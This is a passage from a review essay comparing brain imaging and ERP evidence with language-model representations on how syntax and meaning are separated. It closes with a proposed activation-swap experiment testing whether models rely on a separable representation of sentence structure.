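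Their most informative result may be that GPT-2 trained on the full text predicted activity in most of the brain better than the syntax and meaning models put together. GloVe showed no such advantage. Unlike GloVe, GPT-2 uses context, so the extra information probably concerns how words and structure work together. The researchers had removed this information, which is close to combinatorial semantics, from both restricted models.

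### Word content and word order

In 2024, Kauf and colleagues altered the sentences they gave to a language model and found that the content of the words contributed more than their order to the model's similarity to the brain's language network. Success in predicting brain activity would then be weak evidence that the model and the brain share syntax, since a model could do well just by representing what the words mean.

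However, Hadidi and colleagues list this study among those that split sentences at random between training and test data, which could exaggerate the importance of word content. Sentences from the same passage tend to share a topic and therefore many content words. A regression can use these shared words to predict the average response to the passage. This works even if the words in a sentence are scrambled, but not if they are replaced. The finding may still be right, but it needs to be tested on passages that were not used in training.

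This agrees with Saha and colleagues' finding that their meaning block predicted the language network better than their syntax block. But they used 627 sentences, the same number as the two short-passage experiments that Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed, so the studies probably used the same sentences.

### Shared features, and the role of surprisal

A language model's vector is hard to interpret because each number in it contributes to many things. Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few features chosen from a very large set. The set they relied on most had about 32,000 features, many with a recognisable theme, such as descriptions of places or talk about emotions. They added surprisal, a measure of how unexpected each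 word is, as a separate predictor to see what the features contributed beyond it.

Eight people listened to 200 varied sentences, three times each, in an especially powerful scanner. On average, 18 features were enough to predict a voxel's response about as well as the model's full vector. Across the language network, the regressions used 828 different features, but a few appeared often. The most common responded to places and scenes. Others responded to people, emotions or questions, or to sentences made up of words that the model splits into few tokens, usually common words.

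The researchers located the language areas separately in each person and tested whether features chosen for one voxel could predict activity in another. The features transferred almost as well between different language areas (average score 0.50) as within one area (0.51), which supports Fedorenko's view that the language areas largely share one system. Transfer was weaker between people (0.49) than within a person (0.61). But every regression included surprisal, which predicts activity in all the areas to some extent, so it must account for some of the transfer.

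The areas did differ in how much surprisal explained. It accounted for much of the predictable activity in the frontal areas, and in the middle frontal gyrus adding the model's features did not significantly improve the prediction. In the temporal areas, the features improved it considerably. In two further data sets, one of people reading sentences and one of people listening to stories, the features again added least in the middle frontal gyrus and most in the anterior temporal area.

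Surprisal is high for both grammatical errors and absurd words, so a frontal area that tracks it may be responding to difficulty of any kind. That would fit the evidence that difficult syntax and difficult meaning activate much of the same frontal cortex. The method was also unlikely to detect detailed syntax, because the researchers averaged the features over each sentence and so lost most information about which word played which role. These results therefore don't show that syntax is processed at the front and meaning at the back.

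The usual confounds are less of a concern here. The sentences were unrelated, and their order varied between repetitions, so slow drifts in brain activity should mostly cancel out. Prediction was worse when the researchers paired brain responses with features from the wrong sentences. For the stories, they tested each prediction on a story left out of the regression.

### Phrases and sentences as rhythms

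Another way to look for structure is to repeat phrases and sentences at fixed rates. An, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)*, played four Chinese syllables per second to 26 patients with electrodes inside the brain. Every two syllables made a phrase and every four made a sentence, so activity that rises and falls twice a second follows the phrases, and activity that does so once a second follows the sentences. They also gave such sequences to six language models, treated each syllable as a quarter of a second, and looked for the same rhythms in the units of each layer.

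Sites that tracked phrases were most common near the primary auditory cortex and became rarer towards the inferior frontal gyrus. Sites that tracked sentences showed the opposite trend. Across brain regions, the proportions of the two kinds of site were not significantly correlated (−0.17 on the left and −0.20 on the right). Across the layers of the models, the corresponding correlations ranged from 0.75 to 0.99. An and colleagues conclude that the brain separates the two levels of structure by region, while models process them in the same layers.

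The conclusion about the brain is too strong. The researchers compared only 12 regions, so their data are compatible with even a true correlation of 0.4, although that is still well below the figures for the models.

The correlations for the models may be inflated, because the two rhythms are not independent. Suppose a unit is active only at the first syllable of each sentence, with activity 1, 0, 0, 0, repeated every second. Mathematically, this pattern is the sum of a constant, a wave with one cycle per second and a wave with two:

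¼ + ½ cos(π*n*/2) + ¼ cos(π*n*)

where *n* counts the syllables from 0. The unit follows only sentences, but could pass the test for phrases as well. The same problem affects the brain recordings, where it should have made the two kinds of site occur together. Since they did not, it can't explain the brain result, but it may explain part of the difference from the models.

Phrases and sentences are both levels of syntax, and both have meanings that come from combining words. For comparison, the researchers put the words in random positions, which removes structure and meaning together. The experiment is therefore evidence about whether different regions handle units of different sizes, but not about whether they handle syntax and meaning separately.

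### Deeper layers and later brain activity

Functional MRI is too slow to track the order of brain events after a word, so researchers can't use it to compare that order with a model's layers. In *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* (2025), Goldstein, Ham and colleagues used electrodes on the surface of the brain instead. Nine patients with epilepsy listened to a 30-minute podcast of about 5,000 words, and seven of them had electrodes in the four areas studied.

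The researchers took a vector for every word from each of the 48 layers of GPT-2 XL and reduced it to 50 numbers. To find when each layer best predicted an area's activity, they ran a separate regression for each electrode, layer and delay. The delays ranged from two seconds before the start of the word to two seconds after it, in steps of 25 milliseconds. In the temporal pole, the tip of the temporal lobe, layer 1's predictions were best about 100 milliseconds before the word began, and layer 48's were best about 400 milliseconds after.

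They summarised the pattern by correlating each layer's number with the delay at which that layer best predicted brain activity. A correlation near 1 means that deeper layers match later activity. They did this separately for the 1,709 words that were GPT-2 XL's top guess and the 1,808 that were not among its top five.

| Area | Electrodes | Correctly predicted words | Unpredicted words |
|---|---|---|---|
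| Middle superior temporal gyrus | 28 | −0.24 | −0.10 |
| Anterior superior temporal gyrus | 13 | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| Inferior frontal gyrus | 46 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Temporal pole | 6 | 0.93 | 0.57 |

The inferior frontal gyrus and the temporal pole showed the pattern for both kinds of word, while the anterior superior temporal gyrus showed it only for predicted words. The middle superior temporal gyrus, which is close to the auditory cortex, did not show it. The researchers obtained similar results with Llama-2, a newer model with 32 layers.

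Neighbouring layers have very similar vectors, so the 48 points behind each correlation are far from independent, and the paper's very small p-values overstate the evidence. Two controls are more informative, and in one of them the researchers removed from every layer whatever it shared with the layer that predicted best. The order in the inferior frontal gyrus remained, so the early and late layers did not just contain a weaker form of the best layer's information.

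The other control tested whether a shift from representing the previous word to predicting the next one could explain the result. Because a listener doesn't know a word before hearing it, the researchers took each word's vector from the position of the previous word, where GPT-2 XL predicts the next word. The lowest layers there mostly represent the previous word, and the highest layers mostly represent the prediction. Brain activity related to the previous word comes earlier, so deeper layers could match later activity even if the brain had nothing like layers. The researchers replaced the middle layers with 10,000 sets of simple mixtures of the first and last layers, and found that the real layers showed this order significantly more strongly than the mixtures.

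This shows that the middle layers contribute something, but it rules out only a straight-line change from one word to the next. A model could also switch from the old word to the new one abruptly, or at different depths for different properties. If such a switch explains the order, the order should weaken when the model guesses wrong, because its top layers then don't represent the word the listener hears. The order vanished in the anterior superior temporal gyrus and weakened in the temporal pole, but hardly changed in the inferior frontal gyrus. The frontal result is therefore the best evidence for a more interesting correspondence between model and brain.

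Randomly dividing the data, which made earlier results misleading, is probably not a problem here. Nastase, a co-author, wrote that all his work with this group tested predictions on continuous stretches of data.

### Why this order is not syntax before meaning

The match between deeper layers and later brain activity does not show that the brain processes syntax before meaning. That inference relies on the claim that lower layers handle syntax and upper layers handle meaning, which was made about BERT, a different type of model from GPT-2. Even in BERT, syntactic and semantic information overlap across the layers. Goldstein and colleagues also cite evidence that a layer's role changes with the input, and they doubt that each layer handles one kind of linguistic feature.

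The order also appeared within single areas, whereas in Friederici's model the stages occur in different parts of the frontal and temporal lobes. Goldstein and colleagues found no difference in timing between areas 44 and 45, where the average delays were 155 and 152 milliseconds. They suggest that connections within an area may repeat a sequence of operations over time, and that a network with such loops might resemble the brain better than a transformer does.

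The researchers also ran a more direct test, using four sets of features that explicitly represented speech sounds, word parts, syntax and meaning. The syntactic set gave the part of speech of a word and of the words it was linked to. The four sets predicted brain activity less well than the language models did, and their timing showed no significant order. This result doesn't support a syntax-first sequence, but it is weak evidence against one, because with four levels instead of 48 layers, a correlation between level and delay has to exceed 0.95 to be significant. The researchers add that features constructed in other ways might do better.

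Deeper layers have had more opportunity to use context. The differences in timing between layers were largest in the temporal pole and smaller in the anterior superior temporal gyrus, which fits earlier evidence that areas further from the auditory cortex combine information over longer periods. A gradual build-up of context would produce this kind of order whether the context was grammatical, semantic or both.

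### Surprisal and the waves after a word

A language model's surprisal at a word can also predict the brain's response to that word, without an encoding model of the language model's vectors. Surprisal predicts the N400 well, the wave that grows when a word's meaning fits its context poorly. If a model gives "mouth" a probability of one half after "Jenny put the sweet in her", and "pocket" one sixteenth, their surprisals are 1 bit and 4 bits, and the word with the higher surprisal, "pocket", also produces the larger N400. Michaelov and colleagues (2024), cited by Lepori and colleagues, found that surprisal explains several N400 effects.

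This success doesn't show what the N400 reflects. Zhang and colleagues note that some researchers link it to how predictable a word is and others to how hard its meaning is to integrate. Words that are hard to integrate are usually also improbable, so surprisal should track the N400 on either view. Rare words also tend to have high surprisal, and word frequency has its own effect on the N400, so researchers have to adjust for frequency.

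The P600, the later wave that often follows grammatical errors, fits surprisal much less well. The last words of "The mysterious crime had been solving" and "The envelope was devouring" are both highly improbable, but readers showed only a P600 to the first and only an N400 to the second. Surprisal is a single number that is high for both verbs, so it can't be used to predict which wave will follow.

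In Hahne and Friederici's study, the P600 also disappeared when errors were common. A model that reads each sentence on its own gives an error the same surprisal no matter how common errors are. If the model read all the sentences in order, the surprisal might fall as the errors became familiar, so researchers could test whether lower surprisal explains the missing P600.

Researchers could also divide surprisal into parts. If each word has one part of speech in its context, the surprisal of a word is the surprisal of its part of speech plus the surprisal of the word given that part of speech. For example, if a noun has a probability of one quarter and "pocket" has a probability of one eighth among the possible nouns, the parts are 2 and 3 bits, which add up to 5 bits. Comparing each part with the N400 and P600 would test the syntactic and lexical contributions separately, at least for errors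 that change a word's category. It would not help with "solving", where the problem is the form of the verb and who did what to whom.

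## What the brain evidence can and cannot justify saying about language models

Researchers compare brains with language models for at least four purposes, and each needs different evidence. Some use an idea from the brain to design a network, which succeeds if the network works better, even if the theory of the brain behind it is wrong. Others describe a feature that brains and models share, such as an overlap between syntax and meaning, which requires measurements that mean the same thing in both. To explain a model by analogy with the brain, researchers must also show that both have the feature for the same reason. They need less evidence to use a finding about the brain to predict the result of an experiment on a model, because they don't have to assume that the two work alike, but the result must be able to prove the prediction wrong.

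### A network designed with separate streams

In *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics*, Russin, Jo and colleagues (2019) designed a network around the idea that the brain has partly separate systems for syntax and meaning. On their account, one system stores word meanings, and another, in Broca's area, learns to select among them according to grammatical rules. They cite Caramazza and Zurif's patients, who struggled when only the structure of a sentence showed who did what.

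The researchers wanted to fix a weakness of the networks of the time, which often failed to use a new word in familiar constructions. A person who learns that "dax" is a verb can immediately understand "dax twice". SCAN tests this ability with 20,910 commands in a miniature version of English, which a network has to translate into sequences of actions. "Jump twice", for example, becomes JUMP JUMP. In the hardest version, the training commands include "jump" only on its own, but include "walk", "run" and "look" in many constructions. The test then uses "jump" in those constructions.

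The network processes each word in two streams. The semantic stream turns word *j* into a vector *m*ⱼ that depends on that word alone. The syntactic stream reads the whole command in both directions and gives word *j* a vector *h*ⱼ that depends only on the words before and after it. To choose action number *i*, the network compares each *h*ⱼ with its own current state, *s*ᵢ, and converts the results into weights that add up to one:

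αᵢⱼ = exp(*s*ᵢ · *h*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*s*ᵢ · *h*ₖ)

The network then chooses the action from a weighted average of the semantic vectors, Σⱼ αᵢⱼ *m*ⱼ. The syntactic stream can therefore affect the action only by determining which word the network acts on next.

This helps with "jump twice" because the first word has the same syntactic vector as in "walk twice". A network that has learned to attend to the first word two times in "walk twice" will tend to do the same in "jump twice", and the semantic stream supplies JUMP. The network can still fail, because the syntactic vector of "twice" depends on the verb before it, and "twice" never followed "jump" in training.

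The table gives the average percentage of correct answers on several versions of the test, alongside the best result from the earlier networks that Russin and colleagues used for comparison.

| What the training commands left out | Separate streams | Best earlier network |
|---|---|---|
| A random selection of commands | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| "Turn left", except on its own | 99.9 | 90.8 |
| "Jump", except on its own | 78.4 | 69.2 |
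| Verbs followed by "right" | 99.1 | 23.5 |
| Verbs followed by "around right" | 28.9 | 2.5 |
| Verbs followed by "opposite right" | 10.5 | 47.6 |
| The longest sequences | 15.2 | 18.1 |

The main result for "jump" varied greatly across 25 runs that differed only in their random starting weights. Most runs were nearly perfect, but a few failed badly. The researchers emphasise the median, which was 91.0 per cent. The network did no better than its predecessors on long sequences, and it did much worse on "opposite right", although it had seen "opposite left" and "right" separately.

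The best evidence that the separation helped comes from a control in which the semantic stream also received information about word order. Average accuracy on "jump" fell to 42.3 per cent, though there were only five runs and their results varied widely. In another control, the syntactic vectors could influence the actions directly, and accuracy was 88.7 per cent. The network evidently needed access to the meanings of single words but not a strict barrier between the streams.

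This success is weak evidence about the brain. The best earlier network on "jump" had no separate streams and scored within ten percentage points of the network that had them. Another network without separate streams reached 99 per cent once its training included eight commands that used "jump", while the network with them reached almost 100 per cent with only two. Separate streams made it easier to learn from very few examples, but networks could also learn the task without them.

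The two streams also don't match syntax and meaning as linguists use the terms. "Twice" is part of what a command means, but no action corresponds to it, so the syntactic stream has to handle it. The network separates the meanings of individual action words from everything else, including most of how meanings combine. Russin and colleagues expect the brain's separation to be only relative, and their design would have worked equally well if the brain had no such separation.

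### Networks built from simulated brain areas

*A Biologically Plausible Parser* (Mitropolsky, Collins and Papadimitriou, 2021) starts from the biology instead, simulating brain areas full of randomly connected neurons. At each step, only a fixed number of neurons in each area fire, those with the strongest input. When a neuron fires just after one that sends it input, the connection between them grows stronger. With repetition, this produces assemblies, groups of strongly interconnected neurons that can stand for a word or its role in a sentence.

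The parser has one area for words and others for subjects, verbs, objects and so on. The researchers gave each word a short program that opens or closes areas and the connections between them. "Saw" links the verb area to the subject the parser has already stored, then opens the object area for the noun that should follow. The object area stays closed after "the dogs lived", so the parser can detect that "cats" doesn't belong next.

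The parser analysed all 200 test sentences correctly, at an estimated 0.2 to 0.5 seconds per word, but the sentences followed ten patterns that the researchers had designed it to handle. They present the parser as proof that simulated neurons can parse sentences. They don't claim that the brain parses sentences this way, and they take no position on whether the brain has specialised areas for syntax.

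A later system, described in *Simulated Language Acquisition in a Biologically Realistic Model of the Brain* (Mitropolsky and Papadimitriou, 2025), learns some of this knowledge. It starts with two empty word areas, one strongly connected to a visual area and the other to a motor area. The system receives "dog jumps" while assemblies for the sight of a dog and the action of jumping are both active, and nothing indicates which word goes with which assembly. But "dog" occurs with many verbs, so the same visual assembly is active each time while the motor assembly varies. A stable assembly for "dog" therefore forms only in the word area connected to vision. After training with seven different verbs, "dog" activated much the same neurons each time in that area, but only about 30 per cent of the same neurons in the other word area.

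The system needed about ten sentences per word to tell nouns from verbs and link them to their meanings. It then learned word order well enough to describe new scenes. It did this without backpropagation, which trains language models by sending errors backwards through the network and which nobody has observed in animal brains. Word orders that begin with the object were harder for it to learn, and these orders are very rare in the world's languages. But the researchers already knew they were rare, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. The system ignores words like "the" and can't yet handle abstract words or embedded sentences.

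The 2019 network separates the content of words from their order, and the parser separates grammatical roles. The 2025 learner separates nouns from verbs, but it uses a single assembly to connect a word's sound with its meaning, and the location of that assembly indicates the word's part of speech. The researchers chose these separate parts before any learning began, so none of the networks shows that learning a language produces them. The networks do show that separate parts can work for very small languages, but transformers can handle whole languages without any built-in parts for syntax or meaning.

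### Descriptions at different scales

In *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code*, Nastase and colleagues argue that brains and language models, which both use distributed codes, don't strictly distinguish syntax from lexical semantics. They cite work by Kumar, Sumers and colleagues, who used BERT's attention heads to predict the brain activity of people listening to stories. The heads predicted activity in many language areas, and were much better predictors than grammatical relations that ignored context. Nastase and colleagues also cite evidence that attention heads that seem to pick out direct objects respond to how plausible the object is.

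Nastase and colleagues expect syntax and meaning to be "functionally entangled" in the brain, but the two can share a code without being entangled. The description fits at the scale of voxels in the brain and single units in a model, but linear maps can still separate much of the syntax in a model from the meaning.

### Why a shared feature may have different causes

Because brains and language models differ in several ways, the same feature could arise in each for different reasons, or appear in only one of them.

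One is that a neuron has a location. A connection to a distant neuron takes up space, uses energy and delays the signal, so brains have a reason to keep neurons that work together close to each other. A unit in a language model has no location, and training doesn't penalise long connections. Suppose we gave each unit a position on a sheet and trained the model to minimise

prediction error + λ Σ |*w*ᵢⱼ| *d*ᵢⱼ

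where *w*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between units *i* and *j*, and *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between them. In ordinary training, λ is zero. With a larger λ, units that exchange a lot of information would tend to become neighbours, and patches for syntax might form although the task hadn't changed. Any such patches in the brain might likewise be there to save wiring, and not because language requires them. Nastase and colleagues suggest that giving models a spatial organisation might help to reconcile a distributed code with the very selective problems that some brain damage causes.

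Another difference is that a decoder's layers run in a fixed order, whereas the cortex has feedback connections, so a later area's output may soon affect activity in an early area. When a decoder processes "The horse raced past the barn fell", it treats "raced" as the main verb until it reaches "fell". It can't then change its vectors for "raced", so it has to correct the analysis from "fell" onwards. If the model writes out its reasoning, it can return a conclusion to its lowest layer, but only as words.

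People also have to condense words quickly before the next ones arrive. A transformer has an exact record of everything in its context window, which was 1,024 tokens in GPT-2 and is hundreds of thousands or more in recent models. In people, according to work that Fedorenko cites, the language areas respond more strongly when a word is hard to connect with an earlier part of the sentence, even after researchers allow for surprisal. A transformer performs the same calculation whether it attends to the previous word or to one 20 words back. Some studies suggest that part of the frontal lobe helps to keep words in memory. Transformers have little need for such help, so they may contain nothing that corresponds to that region.

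The last difference is in how words get their meaning. A child can connect "dog" with an animal, and the 2025 learner connects it with simulated vision. Most language models have learned mainly from text, although many newer ones also train on images. A model trained only on text has to derive the meaning of "dog" from the word's relations to other words, including grammatical ones. Any separation between syntax and meaning in such a model is therefore between two kinds of pattern in text. Patients with semantic dementia, by contrast, lose knowledge of the things themselves while their speech remains grammatical.

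### Whether linguistic and neural units correspond

An explanation also has to connect linguistic theory with how a brain or a model works. David Poeppel and David Embick argue that the units of linguistics may have no direct counterparts among the units of neuroscience. Linguists describe noun phrases and the operations that join them, while neuroscientists describe cells, connections and circuits. If area 44 is active when people build phrases, we know where the activity occurs, but not which interactions between cells amount to joining two phrases.

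*Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware* calls the search for locations the "maps" problem, and aligning the two sets of units the harder "mapping" problem. It reports progress on small units such as syllables, so the mismatch may not be permanent.

We know every operation in a language model, and each is simple arithmetic, but we still face the problem of mapping those operations to linguistic ones. Researchers can recover a sentence's syntactic tree from a layer, but they chose to look for that structure, and the model may not use it. To show that a brain and a model "process syntax in the same way", researchers would have to specify an operation that both could perform and then show that both perform it.

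The same difficulty affects Chomsky's claim that syntax is autonomous, or independent of meaning. *Three conceptual clarifications about syntax and the brain* (2023) uses David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the procedure it follows and the physical parts that carry out that procedure. Autonomy is a claim about the problem, so it doesn't predict a brain area that responds only to syntax, and failure to find one wouldn't refute it.

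This is right, but finding a syntax area wouldn't establish autonomy either. Nastase and colleagues object that Marr's levels aren't fully independent and that theorists shouldn't use them to protect rule-based theories from evidence. The 2023 paper does allow some contact between the levels. Any account of how people process sentences has to produce the interpretations the grammar permits, so an account that can't derive meanings from hierarchical structure must be wrong. Evidence about processing can bear on autonomy if a theory connects the two, but a map of active brain areas can't settle the question by itself.

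### Inferences from models back to brains

Fedorenko argues from language models that a robust language system can exist "without spatial segregation". This argument rules out only the claim that every language system must have separate parts. Friederici, Hagoort, and Matchin and Hickok make claims about human anatomy, which could be true even if other arrangements also work.

Drawing a conclusion about the brain from language models requires assuming that both are under the same pressures and have therefore arrived at the same arrangement. This is doubtful because brains, unlike models, are under pressure to keep their wiring short. A model's units have no location, so a model couldn't have the spatial segregation neuroscientists look for, and the lack of it in models isn't evidence about whether the brain has it. Fedorenko's imaging results are much better evidence against a syntax area,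 and they don't depend on this argument.

Acevedo and colleagues suggest almost the opposite in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*. They found that erasing directions for meaning left sentence structure largely intact. If further studies confirm this, they write, autonomous syntax could be a universal property of linguistic representations, in both human minds and language models. They also suggest that encoding syntax separately from meaning may be inherently optimal. The two arguments are compatible because Fedorenko's is about units and theirs is about directions.

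The argument for universality works only if separable directions amount to autonomy in the linguists' sense and syntax is autonomous in people. The first premise may not hold, because a model could follow autonomous rules with thoroughly mixed representations, or have separable representations of word classes without following such rules. Experiments on models also can't show that syntax is autonomous in people.

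The most doubtful premise is that people and models are independent cases, because the models learned from text that people wrote. If human grammar is autonomous, the text will reflect that, and a model that learns to predict the text may pick it up. The model's agreement with people would then not be independent evidence. Acevedo and colleagues also tested only four models, all on short English sentences.

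Researchers could test why syntax and meaning are separable in language models by training models on artificial languages in which word order depends on the meaning of every word. If syntax and meaning still became separable, the likely cause would be the way models learn, which would support the idea of an optimal encoding. If they didn't, the separation in existing models probably came from their training text.

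### A prediction that could fail

Brain evidence is rarely the best evidence about a language model, because researchers can inspect and alter every part of the model directly. But brain evidence can still suggest what to test. Caramazza and Zurif's patients couldn't tell from a sentence which animal was biting the other, though they still knew the words. If a language model relies on a separable representation of sentence structure, changing that representation should change which animal the model's answer gives as the biter, without affecting the information it stores about either animal.

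Two sentences could be used to test this. In "The cat that the dog is biting is black", the dog does the biting. In "The cat that is biting the dog is black", which has the same words, the cat does. Researchers would first collect many sentences that follow each pattern with different words, such as "The girl that the boy is chasing is tall". Then, at a given layer, they would average the model's vectors for each position in a pattern to get that position's syntactic centroid.

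They would then give the model the first sentence and change its vectors as it read. From the vector for "dog", **x**, they would subtract the centroid for that position, **S**₁, and add the centroid for the position that "dog" has in the other sentence, **S**₂:

**x**′ = **x** − **S**₁ + **S**₂

They would do the same for the other words, because attention could otherwise recover the original structure from any vector they hadn't changed. Finally, they would ask the model which animal is biting.

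The predicted answer is "the cat". This is a more demanding test than erasing the structure. A model that had lost the structure might answer at random, naming each animal about half the time, whereas a successful swap should make it name the wrong one nearly every time. The swap should not affect answers to questions about the words themselves, such as which of the two animals barks. In a matching experiment, researchers would swap the directions for "dog" and "horse". The model should then say that a horse is biting the cat, with the roles unchanged. Together, these results would be a double dissociation in the model's behaviour, which the experiments on stored representations haven't shown.

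The centroids also contain information about a word's position in the sentence, so the researchers would need a control in which "dog" changes position but not role, for example because a word is added at the start. That swap should not change the answer. The researchers would also have to repeat the experiment at several layers, since the layer where structure is easiest to read may not be the one where the model uses it.

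The prediction fails if the answer remains "the dog" at every layer, if the model's answers become random, or if the swap also damages its knowledge of the words. Any of these results would suggest that the model doesn't rely on a separable representation of structure that this method can find. The pattern in aphasia would then be a poor guide to how the model processes sentences, even if it is a good guide to how people do.
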